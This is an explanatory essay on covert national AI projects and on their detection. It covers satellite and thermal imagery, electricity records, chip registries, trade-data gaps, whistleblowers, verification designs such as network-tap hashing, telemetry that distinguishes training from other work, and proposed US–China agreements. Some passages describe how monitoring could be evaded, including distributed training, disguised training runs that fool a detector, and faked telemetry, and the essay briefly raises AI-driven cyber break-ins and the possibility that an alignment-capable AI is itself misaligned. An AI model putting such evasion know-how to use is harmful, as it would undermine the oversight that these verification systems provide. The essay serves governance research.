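With ordinary, gradual progress, a hidden project could overcome a 30-fold compute disadvantage after the compute needed for a given result had halved almost five times. If better algorithms brought one halving a year, the project could match the old frontier in about five years without adding any chips. But the same progress would also help its rivals, unless an agreement barred them from using it. Leaked methods are therefore most useful to a project whose rivals have promised not to use them.

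A gradual improvement would shorten the wait, but a breakthrough on the scale Byrnes expects would make the number of hidden chips almost irrelevant. In Epoch AI's October test, AI models failed to reinvent a recent training method, which is slight evidence that such a breakthrough is not close. The test covered only one method and public models, and one success could overturn that evidence.

### Turning a secret system into power

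One participant in the discussion of *AI 2040* argues that even a hidden project with the best AI in the world would lose its secrecy once it put that AI to use. If the plan was to build robots, use them to build better robots and then produce an army of drones, other countries would see the factories and could bomb them. The project could avoid this only if its AI could invent a devastating weapon in a basement, without an industrial base.

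Factories are also slow to build. Another participant, who has worked in industry, points out that even folding sheet metal is very hard for a robot to learn, and that permits and deliveries of raw materials take time whatever software a company uses. The AI Futures Project expects good robots to arrive soon after AI takes over AI research. If so, the building phase would be shorter, but it would still involve mines, power stations and many trucks.

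In a world full of robots and data centres, a hidden project with a superior AI might be able to take control of some of them instead of building its own. The argument that others would notice the project's factories is therefore weaker in *AI 2040*, where the legal economy grows very quickly, than in a world that has dismantled its chip industry.

Some kinds of power need hardly any factories. AI models entered real companies' systems in the test break-ins of 2026, and a better model might disable an enemy's communications or steal its military plans. *International Security*, a paper on how AI could affect the balance of power, describes a scenario in which by 2030 AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster, enough to fit a century of progress into a decade. A country that could suddenly find its rivals' submarines might threaten nuclear forces that had depended on staying hidden.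 It would still have to make the sensors and put them in the sea, but that is much less work than building an army.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give a reason to expect even this to take time. They think AI's abilities will keep improving quickly, but people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. A navy with a new way to find submarines, for example, has to test it, train crews and persuade admirals to trust it. Secrecy would slow all of this, because most of the people who needed to learn the system could not know it existed. The argument is less convincing for a cyberattack the AI carries out by itself, since no institution has to change its habits first.

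A government can also use a secret advantage sparingly. During the Second World War, Britain read encrypted German messages for years. It often sent a reconnaissance aircraft before attacking a ship it had located this way, so that the Germans would blame the aircraft. A hidden AI that gave a government better intelligence or negotiating advice could be useful for just as long, and that government's rivals might blame their losses on bad luck. Taking control of another country would be much harder to disguise.

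## How a hidden project could be found

A secret AI programme needs buildings, electricity, chips and people, and any of these can expose it. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists five kinds of evidence that a country can gather without a suspect's permission: overhead images, energy use, customs data, financial records and reports from insiders. Some of these can show that a large data centre exists but not what it is for. An insider who is willing to talk can reveal the project's purpose.

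### Satellite and thermal images

Satellite photographs show large construction projects well. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a study from the Federation of American Scientists, concentrates on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, enough to run about 36,000 to 71,000 H100 chips at 1,400 watts for each chip and its supporting equipment. If each pixel covers 50 centimetres or less, an analyst can pick out the main halls, electrical substations, rows of backup generators and the large fans on cooling towers.

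One of the study's two cases is a 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Khazna, the company building it, said on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. But an image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and the steel frame was only nearing completion in August. Outsiders could therefore correct the company's account, but they knew where to look because Khazna had announced the project. An image from May 2024, five months before the announcement, shows two fenced construction yards and some storage units, too little to identify the site as a future data centre.

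The other case, xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, shows how analysts estimate a data centre's size. Epoch AI counts the cooling equipment and calculates how much heat it can remove, which gives a power capacity of roughly 200 to 500 megawatts; the published figure is 300. Aerial photographs can also reveal a broken rule. In April 2025, they showed 35 gas turbines at the site, but according to FAS, xAI's permits allowed 15. xAI began removing the extra turbines after the public complained.

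These methods also work in China, which is less open about its data centres. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images and public documents to study one of the country's largest AI sites. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the site's compute at the equivalent of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips and its power at 170 megawatts. That much power would run at least 120,000 H100s, so an analyst who wrongly assumed the site used them would overestimate its compute by about half. Epoch AI avoided this mistake partly by using Huawei's own disclosures, which a secret project would not provide.

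A photograph can't show which chips are inside a building or what they are being used for. FAS also doubts that analysts could reliably find an unknown data centre from images alone, because many look like other industrial buildings and smaller ones may occupy existing offices or factories. Epoch AI has the same difficulty finding data centres in the United States. It warns, in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, that sites under 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of compute, and that even a perfect analysis of a site may not reveal who uses it.

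Thermal images may help find a hidden data centre, because chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, can distinguish objects about 3.5 metres across by their heat, and FAS expects this to be enough to show useful features of a data centre. Wasil and colleagues also consider heat a promising clue. But steelworks and chemical plants are hot too, and FAS leaves testing this method on data centres to future research.

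An extra data centre is also harder to find when nobody agrees on how many there should be. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that published estimates of China's total data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15. It maps more than 1,000 facilities with a total capacity of over 24 gigawatts. Running 500,000 H100s would take 700 megawatts, less than 3 percent of that total.

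### Electricity records

A site's electricity use limits how much computing it can do. Wasil and colleagues suggest that monitors could measure the power supply directly, or obtain grid data through espionage, and then estimate how many operations the site could perform. For example, a 100-megawatt site full of H100s running at 40 percent of their theoretical speed could repeat GPT-5's training in about 27 days.

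Checking electricity use works only for individual sites, because even a 700-megawatt project would use less than a thousandth of China's electricity. Economists have compared China's electricity use with its reported economic growth to check whether officials exaggerated the growth, but a discrepancy of a thousandth would be too small to distinguish from ordinary errors. Local readings are more informative, but a large aluminium smelter also uses hundreds of megawatts, so high use alone wouldn't identify an AI project. Wasil and colleagues think rough measurements may reveal only large violations.

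Electricity use will also become a weaker clue as technology improves. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) cites estimates that each year chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to a third. If both trends continued for two years, a training run that needs 100 megawatts today would need about 4. An agreement that also slowed research on chips and algorithms would keep this clue useful for longer.

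### Why chips are easier to track than data centres

In a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking AI chips from the factory instead of relying on a search for secret data centres, mainly because a dangerous amount of compute might fit in an inconspicuous building. A site with 5,000 H100s uses about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, which they think is too little to stand out.

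Most data centres have nothing to do with advanced AI. In 2024, other work accounted for more than 80 percent of the industry's electricity use. Inspectors who visited every medium-sized data centre would waste most of their time, and governments would object to inspections of those that run their classified networks. An AI agreement is about AI chips, so inspectors would end up looking for the chips anyway.

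Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips, and those factories depend on a small number of suppliers. Counting chips as they leave the factories is much easier than searching a continent for hidden buildings.

To track the chips, monitors would first record where each one is, using the owners' reports, inspections and factory records. They would then make sure it stayed there. Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre and install cameras to show whether anyone removed them. Inspectors could start immediately, but only if the owners let them in. The next section covers checks on what the chips are doing.

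A chip could also prove its location remotely by answering coded messages from servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a reply arrives within one millisecond, the chip must be less than 150 kilometres from the server, since the signal has to travel there and back. This would reveal only the chip's general area, which owners may find easier to accept than an inspection. But the chip signs its answers with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the location. Scher and Thiergart therefore think the chips need better protection against tampering.

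Chip tracking would reveal even a small project if its chips had been in the records from the beginning. It would miss chips that disappeared before the records started, such as the hundreds of thousands already smuggled into China, and any made in a secret factory. Scher and Thiergart also want monitors to watch data centre construction, but they expect chip tracking to be more reliable when a government is trying to cheat.

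### Gaps in trade data

When one country exports a server to another, both normally record it. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, Epoch AI, September 2026) compares Chinese and Malaysian records for 2024 and 2025 and finds the $3.2 billion gap mentioned in the previous section. We would expect such a gap if exporters had hidden the shipments from Malaysian officials while importers declared them in China, where selling the chips is legal.

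At the price in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion in missing exports would buy roughly 180,000 H100e. But some of the servers may have contained no AI chips, and trade records often disagree for innocent reasons. Importers usually include shipping costs while exporters don't, and goods that pass through a third country may be recorded under different names. Shipping costs could not explain such a large gap, but the evidence supports little more than Juniewicz's description of the data as "consistent with" smuggling.

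A single shipment can easily escape notice. According to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026), the servers had arrived from another Asian country, falsely described as electric components, and were due to leave for a third country. At the Supermicro price, they would hold about 700 H100e. The shipment was worth about 0.4 percent of the gap that Juniewicz found, so officials would have to intercept hundreds like it to account for the whole gap.

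Trade data can reveal flows worth billions of dollars, but not where the chips went or who is using them. It also arrives late. Juniewicz's analysis appeared more than eight months after the end of the period it covers, and some of the chips had probably been running for two years by then. The comparison also worked only because China had recorded the imports. If a government left its own purchases out of the statistics, the two countries' figures might match.

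Banks may notice purchases of AI hardware that customs officers miss. Wasil and colleagues suggest requiring banks to report unusually large ones, just as American banks must already report suspected money laundering. This should work better against a company than against a government that controls its own banks.

### Specialists, whistleblowers and spies

When researchers stop publishing or leave their jobs, they can reveal a secret project before it has built anything. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. A secret AI project could be noticed in a similar way if several dozen well-known researchers left their jobs at once and told nobody where they were going. But leading AI companies already keep much of their research private,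 and researchers often change employers, so a lack of publications or a single resignation is weak evidence by itself. Scher and Thiergart consider tracking people with the relevant skills promising, but warn that it raises problems of privacy and national sovereignty.

A whistleblower can expose a project of any size and explain what it is for. The chance that somebody talks depends heavily on how many people understand the project's purpose. If each has an independent 0.1 percent chance of revealing it in a given year, the chance of exposure that year is about 10 percent with 100 such people and 63 percent with 1,000. The number who understand the purpose may be much smaller than the number who work on the project. Most of the Manhattan Project's workers did not know what it was for. AI agents could further reduce the number of people who know by doing work that would otherwise need trusted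 staff.

Money can encourage people to talk. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties that result from their information. Three people who reported Merrill Lynch for misusing customers' money shared $83 million. But an employee of a secret government laboratory may have no safe way to make contact and may face prison. Wasil and colleagues therefore suggest regular in-person interviews, which would give every employee a chance to speak, though the government would have to allow the interviews.

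Spies can find a hidden project without the consent of the people building it. Soviet agents told Moscow about the Manhattan Project years before Harry Truman received a full briefing on it, which he got only after becoming president. An agent or a hacked computer can reveal a small project as easily as a large one. But nobody can predict whether an intelligence service will have a source in the right place. A service that does may keep its discovery secret to protect that source, so an international monitoring body might be the last to learn of the project.

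### When the sites are small

As Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, found with a simulation, spreading a training run over many small sites weakens any method that detects projects by their size. The simulation extrapolates far beyond published experiments, so its exact figures are uncertain, but the general finding supports MIRI's case for tracking chips. Rahman also rates six possible countermeasures:

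| Countermeasure | Effect on private groups | Effect on governments | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
| Registration by memory as well as speed | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |
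| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |

Rahman recommends the first four. They are judgements, not measurements, but it is telling that none gets a "high" rating against governments.

A registry is useful because a spread-out training run is less efficient and needs more chips, so more of them are likely to be in the records. If many registered chips stopped reporting their location at once, that would also be a warning. But Rahman wrote in May 2026 that existing chips had no location checks and that most could not have them added later. The registry would therefore have a gap until today's chips wore out.

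The memory rule would close a loophole in existing proposals, which require owners to register a group of chips based only on its speed. Rahman estimates that it would raise the cost of breaking the rules by roughly half. It would also force a project to run more sites, so more staff might talk and investigators would have more purchases to notice.

Short-notice inspections have a precedent in New START, the treaty that allowed the United States and Russia up to 18 visits a year to each other's nuclear bases. Evidence from one site could lead inspectors to the project's other sites. Rahman advises inspectors to visit all the suspected sites at the same time, because a training run may be able to continue without one of them.

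A project that rents its computing power also leaves records with the company that owns the chips. Seferis and Fist argue in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance Is Likely Feasible* that cloud companies could probably tell when customers split up their work to avoid regulation. This is some reason for optimism about private developers. Such records offer less protection against a government that owns its chips or can order a cloud company to stay quiet.

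### How long earlier secret programmes lasted

Several governments have hidden large weapons programmes from international monitors:

| Programme | Start of the secret work | Exposure | Time hidden | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | 1972, when the treaty banning them opened for signature | 1989 | 17 years | A senior scientist defected to Britain |
| Iraqi uranium enrichment | Early 1980s | 1991 | About 9 years | Inspections after the Gulf War, with help from a defector |
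| Syrian reactor at Al Kibar | About 2001 | 2007 | About 6 years | Israel obtained photographs from inside the building |
| Iranian enrichment plant at Fordow | About 2006 | 2009 | About 3 years | Western intelligence services |
| Iranian enrichment plant at Natanz | About 2000 | 2002 | About 2 years | An exiled opposition group announced it |

The dates depend on what counts as exposure. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States soon accused the Soviet Union of breaking the treaty, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and many Western scientists found this plausible. Vladimir Pasechnik, the scientist who defected in 1989, provided much stronger evidence, and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to the programme in 1992. The discovery of Natanz looks quick only because the table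 counts from the start of construction, but Iran had been researching enrichment in secret since the mid-1980s.

In three of the five cases, a defector or stolen photographs played an important part. Satellites helped confirm several sites once somebody knew where to look. Inspections of declared sites worked poorly by comparison. Inspectors regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear complex in the 1980s while scientists worked on the secret programme in other buildings there.

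The table may give too favourable a picture, because it can't include programmes that nobody has found. It is also an imperfect guide to AI. A biological weapons programme can grow its own bacteria, with much the same equipment as a vaccine factory, whereas an AI project can't make its own advanced chips so easily, which makes it easier to find. Monitors also have far more satellite images than they did in the 1970s.

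A hidden AI project has other advantages over a hidden nuclear one. Uranium enrichment leaves tiny particles that inspectors can find years later, but a training run doesn't. An enrichment plant also has few possible purposes, while the chips used for training could have been doing ordinary commercial work, such as running a shopping website. Seizing the site may not help, since the project could already have copied the finished model elsewhere.

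The most important difference is speed. A six-year delay in detection was tolerable in Syria because the reactor was still unfinished. A large hidden AI project could repeat GPT-5's training within days, so if an agreement had stopped everyone else near a dangerous threshold, the project might cross it within a few months. The AI Futures Project, however, estimates that a covert project would need more than a decade to reach the level of top human experts, which would leave much more time to detect it. Whether detection at the historical pace would be fast enough depends largely on which estimate is closer to the truth.

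### What several sources can achieve together

Weak sources can be powerful in combination. Suppose that four sources (for example, chip records, satellite images, trade data and whistleblowers) each have a 30 percent chance of detecting a hidden project in a given year. If they are independent, the chance that all four miss it for a year is

0.7^4 = 24 percent

To stay hidden for three years, the project has to escape twelve times, and the chance of that is 0.7^12, or about 1.4 percent.

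Real sources are unlikely to be independent, because a project that is good at hiding from one is probably good at hiding from the others. Suppose that half of all projects are careless, and each source has a 55 percent chance of detecting them in a given year. The other half are careful, and the chance is 5 percent. The average is still 30 percent, but the project's chance of survival is very different:

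| Annual chance that each source detects the project | All four miss it for one year | All four miss it for three years |
|---|---|---|
| 30% for every project | 24% | 1.4% |
| 45% for half of projects, 15% for the rest | 31% | 7% |
| 55% for half of projects, 5% for the rest | 43% | 27% |

In the last row, monitors catch nearly all the careless projects within a year, and almost every project that survives for three years is a careful one. More years of the same monitoring then achieve little. A new kind of source that careful projects had not prepared for would help more, which is a reason to fund several different methods even if one appears to work best.

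These percentages are invented. Researchers could get better estimates by having one team plan a hidden project on paper and another team look for it using realistic records.

### What an alarm would mean

A monitoring system can also raise false alarms. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a country has a hidden project. The system detects 80 percent of real projects but raises an alarm in 10 percent of cases where there is none.

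In 1,000 such cases, 50 would involve a real project, and the system would detect 40 of them. The other 950 would produce 95 false alarms. Only 40 of the 135 alarms would be genuine, so an alarm means about a 30 percent chance of a real project. That is six times the original estimate, but the country still probably has none. If there is no alarm, the chance of a hidden project falls to about 1.2 percent.

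Reducing false alarms would help more than catching the last few projects. If the system detected every project, an alarm would still mean only a 34 percent chance that there was a real project. If it detected 80 percent of projects but raised false alarms in only 2 percent of cases, that chance would be 68 percent.

This is a problem for the four-source system described above, because each source adds its own false alarms. Suppose that each source independently has a 5 percent chance of raising a false alarm in a given year. If monitors respond to any alarm, they catch 76 percent of projects within a year, but each response has only an 18 percent chance of being justified. If they wait until two sources agree, that chance rises to 57 percent, but they catch only 35 percent of projects.

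Monitors could avoid much of this trade-off by treating the first alarm as a reason to look more closely. If a follow-up inspection were as accurate as the original system and also found signs of a project, the chance that one existed would rise from 30 to 77 percent.

The second piece of evidence has to be independent of the first. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American intelligence reports described mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. The claim rested largely on one defector, but it seemed more credible because other informants appeared to confirm it. The defector's story turned out to be false, and investigators found no such laboratories after the war.

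## Agreements to hold back, and how rivals could check them

A hidden project is most dangerous when everyone else has agreed to stop. No such agreement exists yet. Developers and governments may all want one but keep racing because each fears that the others will cheat.

### Why both sides may race when neither wants to

Suppose that countries A and B each choose whether to hold back on AI or race. The numbers show how much each country values the result, with A's value first:

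| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose two rivals, A and B, each choose whether to race or hold back. If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A does better by racing in both cases, and so does B, so they both race and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by holding back. Promises don't solve this prisoner's dilemma, because each side gains by breaking them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes signs of the same problem in politics: lawmakers in both the United States and China seem to have backed away from stricter AI rules for fear of falling behind.

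Now suppose that monitors have a 50 percent chance of catching a country that races in secret, early enough for its rival to start racing too. If they catch it, both countries get 1. Racing against a rival that holds back is then worth either 4 or 1, an average of 2.5, and the rival gets an average of 0.5:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0.5, 2.5 |
| **A races** | 2.5, 0.5 | 1, 1 |

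If B holds back, A should now hold back too, because that gives it 3 and racing gives it 2.5. If B races, A should still race. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, so the result depends on whether each side trusts the other to hold back. With these numbers, A should hold back if it thinks B is more than 50 percent likely to do so.

Better monitoring reduces the trust that each side needs. If monitors catch a secret racer with probability q, a country should hold back when it thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is greater than

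(1 − q) / 2q

If q is one-third or less, no amount of trust is enough, and the countries are still in a prisoner's dilemma. If q is 80 percent, each country needs to believe only that the other has a 12.5 percent chance of holding back.

Penalties also help deter cheating. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft from MIRI, uses the rule that cheating isn't worthwhile if the chance of getting caught, multiplied by the resulting loss, is greater than the gain. In the first table, a cheater gains 1 if it succeeds and loses 3 if caught, so monitors need to catch more than one cheater in three. If sanctions reduced a caught cheater's payoff from 1 to −2, the loss would rise to 6, and catching more than one in six would be enough.

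The payoffs could also change without any monitoring. If leaders decided that an AI built in a hurry would endanger its owner too, they might value racing alone at 2 instead of 4, and mutual restraint would again be stable between countries that trusted each other. But leaders can't see whether their rivals believe this. They may be able to monitor what their rivals' chips are doing. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, points to the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. New ways of checking missiles had made possible agreements that neither side could have accepted before.

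### What inspectors would have to establish

Suppose that a country has declared a data centre with 10,000 H100e. It reports that the chips spent the past month training one model and answering customers' questions with another. In the framework that Baker and colleagues propose, inspectors would need to answer three questions about the site:

- **Are the declared uses truthful?** Inspectors could repeat a randomly chosen part of the training and see whether they got the same result.
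- **Do those uses meet the rules?** They could add up the operations in the training run, or test whether the model helps people make weapons.
- **Is all use of the site accounted for?** They could measure the site's electricity use, estimate how much work the chips did, and compare this with the work the country reported.

They would also have to rule out undeclared sites, which the previous section covered.

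Inspectors need a surprisingly accurate answer to the third question. At 40 percent of their theoretical speed, 10,000 H100e perform about 10^25 operations in 30 days. If the inspectors' estimate is off by 10 percent, the country could have used 10^24 operations for something else, which is the most that one of the proposals below would allow for any training run. At a site ten times as large, an error of 1 percent would leave the same number of operations unaccounted for.

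Baker and colleagues describe six ways to get the answers, based on existing research and interviews with 18 experts:

| Method | How it works | How ready it is | Danger to secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep records of their own work for confidential analysis | Unsolved security problems, and some chips may need replacing | High if the features have a flaw, since they see the most |
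| Network taps | Devices on the cables check whether the data passing between chips matches the declared work | Can be added to existing chips, but needs more research | The devices handle sensitive data, so both sides have to vet them |
| Sensors and repeated calculations | Power meters show how much work the chips did, and inspectors repeat samples of it | Can be added to existing chips, but needs more research and secure computers | Meters reveal little, but repeating the work requires code and data |
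| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in private | Ready | Staff could pass on unrelated secrets |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Ready | Questions could stray into unrelated secrets |
| Intelligence services | Spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Already in use | High, because spies can take whatever they find |

Each method could in principle verify compliance by itself, so using several would give inspectors a second chance if one failed. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined cheater could get around the first three until researchers have made substantial progress on them, so in the short term governments would have to rely on the last three. How well those work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

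### Checking the work without taking the secrets

Inspectors with full access to a data centre could settle most questions quickly, but they could also steal the models. Cankaya's design tries to avoid this with hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a piece of data. If anyone alters the data, the code no longer matches, and nobody can work backwards from the code to the data. The system would work as follows:

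1. Devices on the cables in and out of a group of AI servers turn all the traffic into hashes.
2. The devices send the hashes to the inspectors, while the data stays with the owner. The owner receives a copy of everything the devices send and can check that it contains nothing else.
3. Later, the inspectors choose some hashes at random. The owner has to bring the matching data to a sealed computer room on the site. If the data is missing or gives a different hash, the owner has failed the check.
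4. Each side has its own computers in the room. They repeat the original calculation, see whether it gives the same output, and check whether it followed the rules, for example by using only approved models.
5. If both sides' computers agree, a short message leaves the room. Normally it says only that the sample passed.

The parts that both countries rely on are simple ones, such as glass splitters that copy a light signal. Either side can examine these under a microscope, so neither has to trust a chip that the other made.

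Inspectors could check a random sample of calculations instead of all of them. If one calculation in a thousand broke the rules, a sample of 3,000 would include at least one violation 95 percent of the time. That is a small sample, since a large AI site performs millions of calculations a day. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes the hashing step in more detail.

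Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10 percent of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent. It should also use parts already on sale, so that countries could install it within weeks or months. The design still needs guards or cameras at every site. It also needs an agreed way to investigate mismatches, because faulty components can cause them as easily as cheating can. The agreement would soon collapse if inspectors treated every fault as a violation, but countries could cheat without being caught if inspectors excused every mismatch as a fault. For taps on the much faster connections between chips, Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* leaves open whether the split signals would need amplifying and whether factories could make enough of the devices in time.

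Estimates differ on when such systems will be ready. Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that nobody could yet verify compliance with rules about the work done in data centres, but that five years of serious effort would probably make it possible. They assumed difficult conditions, including rapid progress in algorithms and training spread over many small sites. Even with that effort, they expected only limited success with rules for AI weapons, which move around and which armies don't want foreigners to examine. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) sounds more hopeful and lists several things inspectors could check now or soon. But some of these, such as the amount and location of compute, are much easier to check than what the chips are calculating.

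A year later, Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* estimated that the necessary technology was one to two years away. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes a pilot that combines network taps with repeated calculations on a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Amodo is an engineering firm that would profit from a market for this equipment, but its pilot should still show whether the parts work together, though not whether they would survive an attack by a government.

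### Telling training from other work

An agreement that only banned training could use a simpler check. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tested whether readings that Nvidia chips already produce, such as power use, temperature and memory use, reveal whether a chip is training a model. These readings don't include the model, its data or its code, so sharing them reveals little confidential information. Training should be recognisable because it takes about three times as much calculation as running a finished model on the same amount of text.

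The researchers recorded 1,404 runs of 162 tasks on nine kinds of chip and trained a program to sort them. It was right 98.2 percent of the time. It found 98.9 percent of the training and wrongly flagged 3.1 percent of the other work. The researchers then tested it on training that they had disguised in ways the program had not seen before:

| Type of test | Share classified correctly |
|---|---|
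| Several data-centre chips working together | 98–100% |
| All disguises except those designed with inside knowledge of the program | 95% on average |
| Disguises designed with inside knowledge of an earlier version | 43–87% |

The first row is the most relevant to frontier models, which need thousands of chips, but the largest machines in the study had only eight. If the 3.1 percent false alarm rate held in a data centre with 10,000 chips that did no training, the program would wrongly flag about 310 of them. Inspectors would therefore need repeated readings or a second method before accusing anyone.

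The results also assume that the readings are genuine. An owner who controls the software could send false ones, so the method needs tamper-resistant hardware, which Rahman and Tajdari leave to others to develop. The method also can't detect which model a chip is running or what the model is being used for. Cankaya therefore considers checks of this kind too coarse for an agreement that allows some models and uses but not others.

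### Two proposed agreements

Two groups have worked out detailed terms for a deal led by the United States and China. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for MIRI, includes a draft treaty that would halt AI progress for as long as necessary, possibly decades. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, the central text of *AI 2040*, would let AI improve slowly and in public, and delay superintelligence until 2040.

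| | MIRI's agreement | AI Futures Project's deal |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on training | None above 10^24 operations | A temporary halt, then a ceiling on capability that rises in steps |
| Research | Bans work that leads towards superintelligence | Companies publish their algorithms but keep model weights secret |
| Inspections | American and Chinese inspectors on site approve each run above 10^22 operations | Each country audits the other's data centres and the chip factories |
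| Existing chips | Any group larger than 16 H100e moves to a monitored site within 120 days, and can keep running existing models | Inspectors trace nearly all of them and move them to audited sites |
| Decisions | The United States and China each have a veto | The countries negotiate case by case |

MIRI's limits are strict by the standards of 2026. Training GPT-5 took about 66 times as many operations as the agreement would allow, if Epoch AI's estimate is right, and Kimi K2.5 took nearly six times as many. Further training of an existing model could use no more than 10^23 operations. The 16-chip rule supports these limits by making secret training slow. At 40 percent of their theoretical speed, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to perform 10^22 operations and five years to perform 10^24.

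A fixed compute limit becomes weaker as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given result keeps falling by two-thirds each year, a legal run would produce a model as good as GPT-5 within four years. Scher and colleagues therefore propose restricting research as well, although they admit that this is normally a bad idea. Inspectors would interview researchers and restrict larger runs to methods on an approved list.

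Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the AI Futures Project's deal, told Rodriguez and Cox that its first aim is to buy time. AI should improve every year, but without an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up their own development until people can't keep up. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the countries would first declare their compute and stop all training. After long negotiations, they would resume training under shared limits. They would pause in the mid-2030s, when AI matched the best human experts, and use those systems to work on alignment.

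Open research would let each country see what the other's companies were doing and ask for a ban on anything that looked dangerous. It would also help hidden projects. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, estimates that such projects could use 38 percent of all progress under full openness, compared with 7 percent if auditors worked in isolation and almost nothing left the companies. But with isolated auditors, outsiders would learn practically nothing to help them judge whether the AI was safe.

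The choice between the proposals depends largely on how long an agreement could last. If it would hold for decades, waiting is safer than building more powerful systems. If it would probably collapse within ten or fifteen years, the world should use the time to learn how to align such systems, which may require fairly capable AI. Past agreements give some support to the second view. The START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, lasted about three decades in their various forms, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran began to fall apart within three years. Scher and colleagues reply that AI capable enough to solve alignment may itself be misaligned, so the work might begin too late to be safe.

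### Who would settle disputes

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an essay published with a reply from the AI Futures Project, objects that the plan has no procedure for making decisions. In the scenario, a Chinese company discovers in 2031 how to build an AI that keeps learning while it works. Chinese regulators find this acceptable, but American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents argue and threaten each other until China agrees to a ban in both countries.

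According to the essay, agreements exist to avoid this kind of contest. The World Trade Organization, for example, has a process for settling disputes so that the stronger country doesn't just get its way. Without such a process, every new discovery could lead to a crisis between two countries that have each gained the power to wreck the other's economy (the next section explains how). Adding one later may be hard, because any tie-breaking vote that suited the United States would probably alarm China.

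A co-author of the plan replied that the group had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better idea. The co-author also argued that negotiating case by case, with all research in the open, would still be a big improvement on the present. The critic answered that the missing rules could stop governments from signing.

MIRI's draft is clearer about disagreements. The United States and China must both agree to any change, and a large training run needs approval from both countries' inspectors, so a disagreement usually blocks the change or the training run. The agreement's director can tighten the rules in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless both countries accept it. The AI Futures Project could borrow part of this by keeping the current ceiling until both sides agree to raise it. That would not settle what to do about a discovery that a company had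 already published.

The essay also objects to the surveillance the deal would make possible. If people use AI for almost everything, a government that can inspect AI data centres can learn almost everything about those people. The plan guarantees some consumer services that keep no records, but limits them to 100,000 H100e worldwide. Its author replied that the deal would still work if a much larger share of use were private. Cankaya's sealed rooms would help protect people's data from foreign inspectors, but not from their own government.

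### What happens if the deal collapses

Under the AI Futures Project's deal, countries keep building data centres while holding back the AI that runs in them. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* compares this to stacking dry wood in a city while a fire burns outside the gates. In the scenario, the world's compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the deal collapsed in 2033, an explosion that would have taken a year before this growth could take two weeks. If it collapsed in 2040, the explosion could take less than a day. A country that broke the deal could also start using every published method the deal had banned.

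This makes the pause less stable. A country that could win within days might be tempted to try, and one that feared such an attempt might want to move first. Forethought adds that the harm depends on how dangerous AI would be without a deal. A faster race is hardly worse if the race would almost certainly end in disaster anyway, but if the risk was only 10 percent, the extra speed could raise it a great deal.

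Forethought leans towards the reverse policy, at least at first, in which countries stop building chips and let software improve slowly. Countries could switch to building more data centres later, but few would agree to demolish ones they had already built.

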